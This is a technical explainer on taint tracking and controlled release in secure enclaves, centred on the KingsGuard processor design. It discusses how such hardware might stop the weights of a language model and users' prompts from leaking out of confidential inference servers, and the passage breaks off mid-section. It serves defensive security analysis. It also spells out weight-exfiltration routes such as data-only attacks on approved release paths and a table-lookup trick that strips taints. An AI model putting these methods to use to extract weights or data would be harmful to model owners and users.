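# Taint tracking and controlled release in secure enclaves as a limit on what AI models leak

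## Enclaves, taints and permitted releases

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from all other software, including the operating system. Cloud companies rent out machines with enclaves so that customers can process secret data on hardware they do not own. However, the program inside the enclave can still send the data out, by mistake or on purpose.

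Taint tracking and declassification are older ideas from computer security that address this gap. A taint marks data as secret or calculated from a secret. A system that tracks taints copies the mark onto every new value that depends on a marked one, and checks for it wherever data can leave. Declassification deliberately removes a taint so that the data may leave. In *KingsGuard*, Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026) combine enclaves, taint tracking and controlled declassification in one processor. They designed it for ordinary programs and did not test it on AI models, so the idea that it could limit what models leak is an inference.

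### A model on a rented machine

Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to run it in someone else's data centre. The model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. When a user sends a prompt, a program on the rented machine, called the serving code, combines the prompt with the weights in a long series of multiplications and returns an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

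This arithmetic needs the prompt and the weights in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that computing on encrypted numbers is not yet practical at this scale. So secrets belonging to different parties are at some point decrypted in the same machine.

The white paper lists three parties: the model owner, the user and the cloud operator. The people or firms whose data went into training also matter for leaks, as does whoever writes the serving code.

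| Party | Secret | Kept from |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights and architecture | Users, the cloud operator, outside authors of the serving code |
| User | Prompts and answers | The model owner, the cloud operator, other users |
| Owner of training data, such as a hospital | Individual records | Anyone who queries the model or obtains its weights, sometimes the model owner too |
| Cloud operator | None in the model's work; it wants to show that it cannot read the others' secrets | – |
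| Author of the serving code | Usually none, since the others need to inspect the code | – |

Each party has to assume that the others may try to steal from it. The author of the serving code needs the most trust, because that code handles both the weights and the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model owner builds the code, users cannot be sure that it has no hidden function for revealing their data. If the cloud operator builds it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights.

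### What the hardware guarantees

An enclave blocks the easiest ways for a cloud operator to see what a program is doing. The operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and the hardware switches off the debugging features that would let an administrator pause the program and look inside. The heavy multiplications run on graphics processors, which are separate chips, so the protected region has to include them too. Either the graphics processor has its own enclave features, or the enclave on the main processor takes exclusive control of it.

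The model owner still needs to know that the machine is running the right program before handing over the weights. The hardware can show this with an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the code an enclave is running. Gollamudi, Chong and Arden, in *Information Flow Control for Distributed Trusted Execution Environments*, describe steps that apply directly to a model. The model owner asks the rented machine for an attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it together with the parameters for an encrypted channel. The cloud operator relays the signed message. The model owner checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected program's hash, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights over the encrypted channel, which the operator carries but cannot read. A user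 can make the same check before sending a prompt.

A matching hash establishes which program is running, but Gollamudi and colleagues are explicit that enclaves do not establish whether that program deserves trust. Serving code has to parse requests from strangers, and a flaw in the parser can let an attacker read the enclave's memory or run their own code there. Flaws in the libraries and operating-system kernel packaged with the serving code can do the same. The attestation made before the attack remains valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a more serious variant, in which an attacker starts a retired version of the enclave program with a known flaw. If nobody has withdrawn that version's right to the decryption key, the old program passes the check and receives the key, and the attacker can then exploit the flaw to get in.

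Code can also leak by design. A program might include a line, perhaps left over from testing, that writes every prompt to a log outside the enclave. The hardware measures and signs that line as part of the program, and the enclave will run it.

The usual remedy is to have people read the code. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND asks that, for models dangerous enough to attract state-backed thieves, the developer specify, audit and sign the enclave's code in advance, and that the audit establish that the code does not leak the weights. All parties would need access to the source and a way to confirm that the running program was built from it, for example by each building it independently and comparing the results. This is sensible, but difficult for the auditors. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) considered it infeasible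 to trace by hand how information moves through modern systems. They also observed that access control and encryption stop protecting data once a program legitimately reads it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (October 2025) that the technology is very difficult to use securely, in part because programs need hardening against attacks from the host machine.

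The problem is much older than enclaves. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. He noted that a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence, unlike a program that gives wrong results.

### Following a secret through a program

Taint tracking replaces some of the trust in auditors with a check that operates while the program runs. Take three lines in which `weight` is secret and nothing else is:

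```
score = weight * input
total = score + 7
send(total)
```

The first line multiplies a tainted number by an untainted one, and the result is tainted because one tainted operand is enough. The second line adds a harmless constant, and `total` inherits the taint from `score`. At the third line, the check finds that the data about to leave is tainted and blocks it. The programmer only had to mark `weight` at the start and did not have to anticipate this particular leak.

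A taint records that a secret went into a value, but not how much of the secret the value still contains. If the first line were `score = weight * 0`, the simple rule would still taint `score`, even though `score` would always be zero and reveal nothing about `weight`.

Labels can carry more information than a single mark. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) showed that labels can form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least label that covers both. A value computed from a medical record and a financial record then carries both restrictions. In a model, the product of a weight and a number from a prompt would carry both the model owner's label and the user's, which a one-bit taint cannot tell apart.

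Processor designs with hardware taint tracking appeared in 2004. *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Suh, Lee and colleagues, 2004) used one-bit tags to track untrusted input, so that an attacker could not turn it into instructions or jump addresses. *RIFLE* (Vachharajani, Bridges and colleagues, 2004) tracked secrets, under a policy that the user sets and the programmer cannot override.

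All the movement of information in the three-line program is explicit flow, meaning that the program passes information on by copying a value or calculating with it. Information can also travel through a program's choices. This fragment adapts an example from Sabelfeld and Myers:

```
leak = 0
if secret_bit == 1:
    leak = 1
```

When the program ends, `leak` equals `secret_bit`, even though the program never copies `secret_bit` and writes only the public constants 0 and 1. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes on because a secret determined which branch the program took. A program that does this for every bit of a key will have copied the key.

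Tainting everything the program writes inside a branch that depends on a secret catches the leak only when the bit is 1. When the bit is 0, the program skips the assignment, so `leak` remains an untainted 0 and anyone who reads it learns the secret. Denning's definition of implicit flow already covered the effects of *not* executing a statement. To catch this leak, a tracker must account for what would have happened on the path the program did not take.

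An analysis done before the program runs can look at both branches. A tracker that works only at run time can treat everything after the branch as secret to be safe, but then marks accumulate until results carry stricter labels than their intended use allows. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and took it as a reason to prefer analysis in advance. Vachharajani and colleagues disagreed, arguing that run-time tracking can be just as secure, though their own system first rewrites each program so that the hardware can account for its branches.

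Enclaves make implicit flows easier to exploit, because the cloud operator carries all of an enclave's traffic. In an example from Gollamudi and colleagues, an enclave sends an encrypted message only if a secret condition is true. The operator cannot read the message but can see whether it was sent, and so learns whether the condition is true. Serving code that sent an encrypted alert whenever a prompt touched on a sensitive subject would leak information in the same way.

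### Noninterference, and why a model cannot have it

Noninterference is the strict standard against which researchers judge all this. It is the property that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. If *p* stands for a program's public input and *s* and *s′* for any two values of the secret, it requires

out(*p*, *s*) = out(*p*, *s′*).

A program that returns *p* + 1 satisfies this definition. A program that returns the remainder of *s* divided by 2 does not, and neither does the fragment with `leak`, since its result differs between a secret of 0 and a secret of 1. The definition applies however the information gets out, so it covers explicit and implicit flows equally. A program can satisfy it when the observer reads only the output, but fail when the observer can also measure running time or power use. Leaks through timing, memory access patterns, power or packet sizes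 are called side channels.

If the secret is a model's weights and the outsider is a user reading the answer, noninterference would require the same answer from every possible set of weights. A trained model would have to reply exactly as one with random weights does. Taint tracking would similarly mark every token of the answer as tainted, because each is computed from tainted weights and a tainted prompt. Encrypting the answer for the user doesn't remove the taint, because the encrypted text is also computed from tainted data. A rule that nothing tainted may leave the enclave would therefore block every reply.

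Ordinary programs have this problem too. Allaqband and colleagues write that blocking all tainted data would cripple an enclave, which has to return results and call on the operating system. Sabelfeld and Sands give everyday examples in *Declassification*. A payroll system may publish the average of secret salaries. A password checker reveals a little even when it rejects a guess, because the person guessing can rule out that password.

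Such programs need a weaker standard, and Sabelfeld and Sands show how to state one exactly. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, then any two secrets that are both odd, or both even, must lead to identical observations. Similarly, two sets of model weights that give the same answers to the prompts users have sent would have to look the same from outside in every other way. A system that met this requirement would leak nothing beyond the answers, but it would leave open how much the answers themselves reveal, which is a large gap for a model.

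What may leave is also only one part of a release policy. Sabelfeld and Sands sort policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when, and show how a policy that settles one of these can fail on another. For example, a shop may be allowed to log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which four can collect all sixteen digits over four purchases, even though each purchase complies with the rule. KingsGuard's approved release path, a route through the program along which tainted data may leave, is fixed at build time and belongs mainly under "where". A user who can ask a model thousands of questions is in much the same position as the attacker in the credit card example.

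So with a model, the hard part is deciding which tainted data may leave the enclave and on what terms. That depends heavily on which leak one is trying to prevent.

### Three kinds of leak

An intruder could exploit a bug to copy the weights out of the enclave, or a developer of the serving code could plant a function that does so. Either would harm the model owner. Taint tracking is better suited to this leak than to any other. Serving a model never requires the raw weights to leave in readable form, so prohibiting this outright doesn't interfere with the service. The weights are also much larger than normal output. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes, while an answer is usually a few kilobytes.

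Training data can leak through weights that the model owner deliberately publishes or delivers to a customer. Training computes the weights from the records, so under the taint rule the weights carry the records' taint, and releasing the weights declassifies whatever they hold of every record at once. Running the training inside an enclave protects the records during training but does not limit what a recipient can later work out from the finished weights. The loss falls on the hospital or its patients, and the model owner may not want to prevent it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers serving a finished model but not training one.

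Secrets can also leak through ordinary answers, even when nobody has broken in and the serving code has no fault. An answer sent by the approved path to an entitled user may contain a training record, a passage from a confidential document given to the model, or another small piece of evidence about the weights. A check on the path cannot distinguish this answer from a harmless one. Lampson described a closely related problem in 1973, in which the approved output was a bill. The owner of a service has to receive a copy of the bill, so a dishonest service can encode the customer's data in the amounts. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's form would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. A model's answer is far longer than a bill, and its form is much harder to restrict.

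## How one-bit taints and control-flow hashes decide what leaves an enclave

KingsGuard decides whether secret data may leave an enclave by checking the path the program took before trying to send it. One bit marks each piece of data as secret or not, and a running hash records the jumps and branches the program has taken. Allaqband and colleagues published the design in May 2026 and presented it that November at CCS, an academic conference on computer security. They started from an enclave similar to Intel's SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and they expect the same tracking to work in other kinds of enclave.

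### What the design trusts

Programs on a KingsGuard machine run at three levels of privilege. The enclave and all other ordinary programs run at the lowest level, and the operating system runs above them. The security monitor runs at the highest level. It is a small trusted program that creates enclaves and handles every entry and exit, so an application must go through it to use the enclave.

The attacker controls the operating system and that application. The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and which pages of physical memory it gets, but it cannot read those pages. An ownership table in the processor records which enclave owns each page, and the processor blocks all other access to that page. The enclave can use its own pages and any page without an owner. It needs the unowned pages to exchange data with the rest of the machine, but they are also the easiest way for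 a secret to get out.

The attacker may also exploit a bug in the enclave's program and take control of it from within. This is the main case Allaqband and colleagues had in mind. They also cover some hardware flaws, such as a register that keeps its contents when the processor switches programs. They trust the rest of the processor, the monitor, and secure boot, which ensures that the machine loads the genuine monitor at start-up. Their threat model leaves out timing channels, physical attacks and denial of service, and assumes that the platform stops devices from reading enclave memory without going through the processor.

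The design also depends on an honest developer. The developer says which data is secret and which routes through the program may release it, and a dishonest one could leave a secret unmarked or approve a route that leaks it. KingsGuard therefore protects code that was written in good faith but has exploitable flaws. It helps against a deliberately planted function only if somebody else reviews the marks and the approved routes, which should be less work than auditing the whole program.

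### From an annotation to a bit in memory

The developer annotates each sensitive variable in the source code so that the compiler puts it in a dedicated section of the binary, the compiled program file. The build process then adds one taint bit for each 64-bit word in that section and stores these bits in a separate section. Another new section holds the hashes of the approved release paths.

Both new sections carry a digital signature, which the monitor verifies when the operating system loads the program. The monitor then copies them into memory that only it can access. A hostile operating system could try to withhold the sections to start the enclave without taints, so the monitor creates an enclave only if both are present.

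While the program runs, its taints are in shadow memory, a reserved region that holds one bit for every 64-bit word of main memory. The operating system and ordinary programs cannot access this region. A standard page of 4,096 bytes contains 512 words, so its taints take up 512 bits, or 64 bytes. The scheme uses about 1.6% extra memory.

The monitor has to place taints page by page, because an operating system usually gives a page a physical address only when the program first touches it. That first touch causes an interruption called a page fault. The monitor intercepts the return from each page fault and checks whether the new page belongs to the sensitive section. If it does, the monitor copies the page's 64 bytes of taints to the matching place in shadow memory. It finds them by dividing the page's position in the section by 64, so a page that begins 8,192 bytes into the section has its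 taints at byte 128 of the monitor's copy.

Everything else starts out untainted, including memory the program requests while running. This memory becomes tainted only when the program writes tainted data to it.

### How taints spread

Each register in the processor also has a taint bit. When the enclave loads a word from memory, the hardware sends a second request to shadow memory and fetches the word's taint along with it. When the enclave stores a word, the hardware writes the taint back. The rules are short:

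| Instruction | Effect on the data | Effect on the taint |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or logic on two registers | c = a op b | c is tainted if a or b is tainted |
| Arithmetic or logic with a constant | c = a op constant | c takes the taint of a |
| Load | A register receives a word from memory | The register takes the word's taint |
| Store | A word in memory receives a register's value | The word takes the register's taint |

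Suppose a program loads a secret 5, adds a public 7 and stores the result in a buffer inside the enclave. The load sets the register's taint to 1, the addition passes that taint to the sum, 12, and the store sets the buffer's taint to 1. If the program later overwrites the buffer with a public 0, the store rule sets the buffer's taint back to 0, because the taint describes only the value currently in the buffer.

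These rules cover explicit flows, such as copying and calculation. Allaqband and colleagues' table has no row for branches, so implicit flows are a weak point.

Some other designs also record whose secret a value contains. *BliMe* (ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor whose tags can be several bits long, so that each client's data carries its own number. The processor raises a fault if an instruction tries to combine data from two clients, whereas KingsGuard would mark the result as secret. KingsGuard's coarser rule has an advantage for a language model, because if the weights and the prompt had different *BliMe* tags, the program would stop the first time it tried to multiply them.

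### Three checks at the boundary

Tainted data can move freely inside the enclave. The processor intervenes when that data might leave through stores, addresses or shared registers.

When enclave code tries to write a value to memory outside the enclave, the processor checks whether the value is tainted. If it is untainted, the processor writes it. If it is tainted, the processor writes it only if the program has followed an approved release path, and otherwise writes zeroes in its place. The same check applies to data sent to a network card or a disk, because device drivers run outside the enclave and their buffers have addresses outside it.

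A program can also leak a secret without writing it anywhere. Say the secret is 37, and the program reads from page 37 of a large array outside the enclave. The operating system can see which pages the program has touched, so it learns the number. The SGXDump attack extracts data from SGX enclaves this way. KingsGuard taints the address because the program calculated it from a secret, and the processor checks addresses as well as data. If a tainted address points outside the enclave, the processor replaces it with one fixed outside address, so the program touches the same page whatever the secret is. This rule applies even on approved release paths.

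The monitor clears the general-purpose registers whenever the enclave exits, but some shared registers, such as configuration registers, may keep their values. Each time the enclave writes to one of these registers, the processor labels the register with the enclave's identity number. Any program with a different number that reads the register gets zeroes. The label applies to public values as well as secret ones, so an enclave cannot use these registers to communicate with the outside.

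In all three cases the program keeps running with the substituted value. *BliMe* is stricter and stops a program that tries to use tainted data as an address or to decide a branch, even inside the protected area. Existing programs constantly do both, and KingsGuard lets them continue.

### Hashing the route

The check on stores depends on a record of the route the program has taken. Each time the program reaches a jump or branch, a unit in the processor notes the address of that instruction, *s*, and the address of the instruction that the program executes next, *t*. It then updates a 256-bit hash:

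H₀ = hash(init, s₀, t₀)

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, tᵢ)

Here "init" is a fixed starting value. If the program does not take a branch, *t* is the following instruction, so the two outcomes of a branch give different hashes. Each hash also includes the previous one, so the current value depends on every jump since the program entered the enclave and on the order of those jumps.

At build time, the developer lists the paths in the compiled program that may legitimately release data. The final hash of each path goes into the binary, and these hashes form the approved set H*. At run time, a tainted store to outside memory succeeds only if the current hash is in H*. The hardware then removes the taint and completes the store.

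The hash resets each time the program exits the enclave. Interrupts can arrive at any moment, so treating them the same way would make the hash unpredictable. Instead, the hardware pauses the hashing when an interrupt arrives, keeps the current value and continues from it when the enclave resumes.

*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) uses a running hash of this kind to check small embedded devices remotely. The device runs its program, signs the final hash and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with a database of valid hashes. The verifier can therefore detect a problem only after the program has run. KingsGuard compares the hashes inside the processor before the data leaves, so it can prevent the leak.

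Loops are a problem for any such scheme. If every pass through a loop changed the hash, a program would need a separate approved hash for each possible number of passes, and with several loops the combinations would grow exponentially. Abera and colleagues hash each loop as if it were a small program of its own and merge the result when the loop ends. KingsGuard has a simpler rule, which adds a loop to the hash just once:

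Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, address of the loop condition, address of the loop entry)

The hardware identifies a loop by a conditional branch that jumps backwards. A program that encrypts 3 blocks of a message and one that encrypts 300 produce the same hash. This keeps the approved set small, but the hash does not record how many times the loop ran.

Ordinary branches still multiply the number of possible paths. A program with 10 two-way branches in a row can have up to 1,024 paths, and one with 30 can have more than a billion. Abera and colleagues tested their scheme on a syringe pump controller with about 13,000 instructions, and wrote that exploring every path of a general program is an open problem. KingsGuard needs only the paths that end in a legitimate release, but each of these starts at the enclave's entry, so all the branches along the way add to the number of paths.

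### An encrypted message and a stolen key

Allaqband and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an enclave that holds a session key, a temporary key for one conversation. The enclave may send out messages that it has encrypted with the key, but never the key itself. A simplified program with made-up addresses shows how the rules apply:

```
100  load the session key
104  if there is no message, jump to 140
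108  encrypt one block of the message with the key
112  if blocks remain, jump back to 108
116  store the encrypted message outside the enclave
```

The developer has marked the key, so the register loaded at 100 and the encrypted message are both tainted. On the approved path there is a message, so the program does not jump at 104, and H₀ = hash(init, 104, 108). The loop adds one more step, H₁ = hash(H₀, 112, 108). When the program reaches 116, the processor detects that a tainted value is about to leave the enclave. It finds the current hash, H₁, in the approved set, so it removes the taint and releases the encrypted message.

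Suppose an attacker exploits a memory bug to make the program jump to a different store instruction while the session key is in a register. The processor hashes this jump like any other, but the resulting hash matches none in the approved set, so only zeroes leave the enclave.

In this example, the key and the encrypted message have the same taint. The taint makes the processor check the store, and the hash alone determines whether the store is allowed. An attacker who diverts the program can't restore the approved hash by jumping back to the approved code, because each later hash value depends on the diverted one until the program leaves the enclave. But the hash covers only control flow, so a data-only attack that replaces the contents of the message buffer without changing the control flow would produce the approved hash.

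### A hypothetical layout for a language model

A version of this design for a language model is hypothetical. The simplest one would run the whole model on the main processor, inside one enclave, where KingsGuard can track taints through every calculation.

Running a language model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor is possible, though slower than using graphics processors. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models entirely inside Intel enclaves on ordinary server processors. With the 7-billion-weight version on a single processor, SGX reduced the number of tokens per second by about 5% to 6% compared with the same machine without an enclave. The 70-billion-weight version did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and when spread over two, it could no longer produce a token every 200 milliseconds, roughly the speed at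 which people read. None of these enclaves tracked taints, which would add further overhead.

Size would be an obstacle for the largest models. The taints for 400 gigabytes of weights would take up a manageable 6.25 gigabytes more. But the prototype's ownership table uses one 64-bit hardware register for each page of memory. The same weights would need about 98 million registers, so a server version would have to store the table some other way.

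The weights, prompts and secret keys would start out tainted. The propagation rules would then taint nearly everything the model computes from them, including the intermediate results that the serving code stores to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each token. The serving code and simple counters, such as the number of requests, would remain untainted and could leave the enclave freely.

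Under the published rules, the token a model chooses next would come out untainted, through the same kind of implicit flow as in the earlier `leak` example. The model gives each possible token a score, and a simple program loops through the scores, compares each with the best so far, and records the position of the highest. The scores are tainted, but the position comes from a loop counter that is never combined with them. Encrypting the answer with a tainted key would taint it again, but until then a hijacked program could send the answer out in readable form without triggering any check. To prevent this, the serving code would have to restore the taint right after choosing each token.

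**How the weights would get their taints.** KingsGuard attaches taints when the developer builds the program, but a model's weights normally arrive later. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave program is a generic loader that can run many models. The loader's file is not confidential, so it cannot contain the weights in readable form. The weights arrive encrypted, and the loader gets the key after attestation.

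One option is to reserve a large buffer for the weights in the program's sensitive section. In one test, Allaqband and colleagues similarly mark the buffers for incoming encrypted data at build time. Whether the marks survive depends on how the data gets into the buffer. If the enclave's own code copies it in from outside memory, the store rule gives each word the incoming data's taint of 0, which erases the mark. If the monitor copies it in, the mark should survive, since the hardware updates taints only while the enclave is running.

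Another option uses the propagation rules themselves. The developer could mark a single word in the binary as secret and set it to zero. When the key for the weights arrives, the loader would combine the two:

```
key = received_key XOR marked_zero
```

Combining a number with zero in this way leaves its value unchanged but taints the result, because one of the inputs was tainted. Every weight that the loader decrypts with this key then becomes tainted too. The same trick would restore the taint on a chosen token. It needs no new hardware, but it works only if the loader runs this line before an attacker gets control and the compiler does not remove the seemingly pointless operation.

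Taking the job away from the loader would be safer. *BliMe* has a hardware unit that decrypts incoming data and taints it in one indivisible step, so the decrypted data never exists without a taint, even if the attacker controls all the software. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the task to a small trusted program, which loads a language model's weights at start-up and labels them as parameters. KingsGuard's monitor could do the same. It already writes to shadow memory after page faults, so it would need one more function that taints a given range of memory on request, and a rule that it releases the key for the weights only after tainting that range.

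*CONFLLVM* (2017) presents a blunter solution, a compiler that protects private data. In one test, an image classifier runs inside an SGX enclave and the compiler treats all the data in the enclave as private. The only way out is a small trusted routine that reports which of ten classes the image belongs to. This means nobody can forget to mark data as private, but a model server would need an approved way to send out even harmless status messages.

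The main approved path would take a finished answer, encrypt it with the user's session key and send it. The enclave would probably need another approved path for setting up that key, because in a typical key exchange each side sends a public value calculated from a private one, and if the private value is tainted, so is the public one. No approved path would send the weights.

Listing these paths for today's serving code would be very difficult because far too many routes lead from the program's entry to the point where it sends an answer. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, a popular serving program, and 2.4 million in PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath it. The code also changes quickly, with about 7,500 updates to vLLM in a year. Since the hashes contain addresses, an update that shifts the code along a release path would change that path's hash.

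KingsGuard restarts the hash at each exit, which offers a way around this. The serving code could compute the answer during one call to the enclave, leave it in enclave memory and exit. The application would then call the enclave again, and the program would go straight to a short routine that encrypts the answer and sends it. That path could be a few dozen instructions long, with a handful of branches, and a developer could keep it unchanged while the rest of the code changes.

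However, the hash would no longer cover the computation. An intruder who took over the program during the first visit could not send anything tainted directly, but they could put a piece of the weights where the answer should be. In the second visit, the release routine would encrypt that piece and send it to the user with a valid hash. If the user was working with the intruder, that piece of the weights would be stolen. A fixed limit on answer length would slow the theft but not stop it. Hashing the longer path would catch more hijacks, but that path could be impossible to list.

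The simple layout no longer works if a graphics processor does the multiplications, because KingsGuard treats any such chip as a device outside the enclave. The threat model assumes that devices cannot access enclave memory directly, so the enclave would have to send the weights to the chip.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which the graphics processor has its own enclave. The program on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the graphics processor and sends them across. In KingsGuard this transfer would need an approved release path, so the owner could no longer rely on the rule that no path ever sends the weights. The model's security would then depend on that path always encrypting the weights with the right key. KingsGuard's taints would no longer track the weights once they reached the graphics processor.

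## What has been proved, and what the published rules leave open

KingsGuard has formal rules but no security theorem. Allaqband and colleagues write down what the hardware does at each load, store and release, then argue, one class of attack at a time, that these rules stop known leaks. Researchers working on related systems have proved general guarantees, and comparing KingsGuard's rules with theirs shows what the design covers and misses. The gaps described here are deductions from the published rules, not experimental results, and the prototype may do more than those rules require.

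### What a path hash controls

Sabelfeld and Sands ask four questions about a release policy (what, who, where and when), and KingsGuard addresses them very unequally. Before the hardware releases a tainted value, it checks only that the current control-flow hash is in the approved set.

| Question | What KingsGuard fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where | The stretch of code from which tainted data may leave | – |
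| When | The order of jumps since the program entered the enclave | Clock time, the number of visits and their order |
| Who | The developer chooses the paths at build time | Whether an attacker's input influenced the release, and who receives the data |
| What | Nothing beyond the taint bit | Which secret leaves, and how much of it |

The hash changes only at jumps and branches. Once it matches an approved value, every tainted store before the next jump succeeds, whatever data it carries.

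A model owner would want a rule about content, such as "release the answer and nothing else computed from the weights". KingsGuard can only approximate this rule, by approving the path the program normally takes to send answers. This works as long as the program sends only the answer when it takes that path.

### Changing the data but not the path

Suppose the release routine encrypts and sends an answer eight bytes at a time. A 4,096-byte answer takes 512 passes through the loop, and 400 gigabytes of weights would take 50 billion. Both produce the same hash, because KingsGuard adds a loop to the hash only once, however many times it runs. An attacker who can overwrite the variable holding the answer's length can therefore make the routine send whatever follows the answer in memory without changing the hash. Encryption doesn't protect that data if the attacker is also the user, because the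 user can decrypt it.

The monitor could limit this, because when an enclave asks the operating system for a service, the monitor checks the size of the outgoing data before copying it. Allaqband and colleagues do not specify what size it accepts, and a limit on the size of each request would not limit the number of requests.

The published formula also doesn't make clear whether the hardware hashes a branch inside a loop on every pass. If it does, the final hash depends on the number of passes and the branch's outcome on each one, so the developer would have to approve a separate hash for every combination. If it doesn't, an attacker can change an outcome without changing the hash.

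Besides the length, an attacker could change the answer's address and the encryption key, which the release routine also reads from memory. If they replace the address with that of the weights, the routine encrypts and sends weights. If they replace the key with one they know, they can decrypt the result without being the user. Checks based on control flow alone, including the remote attestation scheme of Abera and colleagues, miss these data-only attacks, because a valid path is evidence that the program executed the expected instructions but not that it used the expected data.

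A program can also check one value and then use another. For example, the serving code might read a maximum answer length from memory it shares with the operating system, confirm that it is at most 4,096, and read it again before copying. In a time-of-check attack, the operating system pauses the enclave between the two reads and substitutes a larger number. The pause leaves no trace in the hash, which continues after an interrupt. The programmer can prevent the attack by copying the number into enclave memory before checking it, but has to remember to do so.

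Allaqband and colleagues list three published time-of-check attacks among those that KingsGuard prevents. This seems to conflict with their discussion of related work, where they note that some time-of-check attacks follow the expected control flow and so evade path checking.

Both statements can be true because KingsGuard does more than check paths. An ordinary path checker accepts every legitimate path through the program, while KingsGuard's approved set contains only the paths that may release secrets. For example, a time-of-check attack could make a routine that reports the server's request count send a secret key instead, without changing any jump. An ordinary path checker would accept this, but KingsGuard would detect a tainted value on a path not approved to release secrets and send zeroes. It would also stop an attack that uses the altered value to corrupt memory and then divert the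 program.

That leaves attacks that swap the data on an approved release path, such as the one on the answer's length. The analysis by Allaqband and colleagues doesn't address these attacks, because in its example of this class, the attacker diverts the program instead.

### When the taint disappears

All these attacks still have to pass the hash check. A secret that loses its taint can leave without a check, because the hardware compares hashes only when a tainted value is about to leave.

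Many taint trackers follow explicit flows and ignore branches. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues worked out what such a tracker can guarantee. Their definition takes one run of a program and keeps only the steps that change data or produce output. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every possible run, those steps would produce the same output whatever the secrets were. The earlier `leak` fragment satisfies this definition because each run writes only public constants, even though its result reveals the secret bit.

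Schoepe and colleagues proved that a taint tracker for a simple machine language enforces explicit secrecy. If the tracker doesn't stop a program, the program satisfies this property from the state in which it started. They also defined a version for programs that release data on purpose, in which an observer may learn something new only at a marked release. This version is probably the closest existing definition to what KingsGuard is meant to achieve.

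Even that guarantee would be weak against KingsGuard's attacker. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is a particular problem with malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. An attacker who controls an enclave's program can do the same.

**Choosing a token.** Ordinary code can lose a taint without any attacker, as with the untainted token in the hypothetical layout. Here is that loop for a greedy decoder, which always picks the token with the highest score. It has three tokens to choose from, with scores of 2, 9 and 4:

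```
best = score[0]
index = 0
for i in 1, 2:
    if score[i] > best:
        best = score[i]
        index = i
send(index)
```

| Step | `best` | Taint of `best` | `index` | Taint of `index` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `i` = 1, and 9 is greater than 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `i` = 2, and 4 is not greater than 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The counter `i` starts as a constant and grows by 1 on each pass, so it stays untainted under the rule for constants, and `index = i` copies an untainted value. The result of the comparison is tainted, but the program uses it only to decide the branch.

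At `send`, the hardware therefore releases the token's number in the model's vocabulary without checking the hash, so an entire answer could leave this way, one token at a time.

Allaqband and colleagues mention control-flow operations among the instructions their rules cover, so the prototype may handle branches in a way their published table omits. As in the `leak` fragment, tainting whatever the program writes inside the branch would not be enough, because `index` would remain an untainted 0 if the first score were the highest.

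A version without the branch always keeps the taint:

```
bigger = score[i] > best
index  = bigger * i + (1 - bigger) * index
best   = bigger * score[i] + (1 - bigger) * best
```

Here `bigger` is 1 or 0 and has the taint of the scores, which the multiplication passes on to `index`. A developer could write the decoder this way, but would also have to check the compiled program. ElAtali and colleagues warn that a compiler unaware of the taint rules can introduce dependencies that are not evident from the source code.

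Even if the serving code restored the taint after choosing the token, the next step would lose it. The code turns the token's number into text by looking it up in a public vocabulary table. KingsGuard's load rule gives the register the taint of the word in memory and ignores the taint of the address, so the text is untainted even though a tainted number selected it. KingsGuard checks tainted addresses only when they are outside the enclave. The serving code would therefore have to restore the taint again after the lookup.

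Schoepe and colleagues proved their theorem for a machine with a stricter rule, under which a loaded value is tainted if either the word in memory or its address is tainted.

An attacker in control of the enclave's program could use KingsGuard's weaker rule to remove the taint from any data. They would look up each secret byte in a table of 256 public bytes, in which entry 0 contains 0, entry 1 contains 1, and so on. Each lookup returns the same byte without its taint, so a short loop could copy out the weights without triggering a single hash check. This is a serious gap, because a hijacked enclave program is the main case that KingsGuard's designers had in mind. Adding the address's taint to the load rule would stop this attack, but it would also taint more harmless data. Even then, the attacker could branch on each secret bit and write out a public 0 or 1.

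One taint bit covers an eight-byte word, enough for four two-byte weights. The published store rule sets this bit to the taint of the new value and does not distinguish between writing a whole word and writing part of one. Read literally, the rule lets a program remove the taint from seven secret bytes by writing one public byte beside them. To fix this, the hardware could clear the bit only when the program overwrites the whole word.

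### A processor that forbids the risky steps

*BliMe* avoids most of these problems by stopping any program that attempts the operations that cause them. ElAtali and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all the software on the server, including the program that processes the data. They trust the hardware, which includes a separate security chip. That chip agrees on a key with each client and passes it to an encryption unit, and the server's software never has access to the key.

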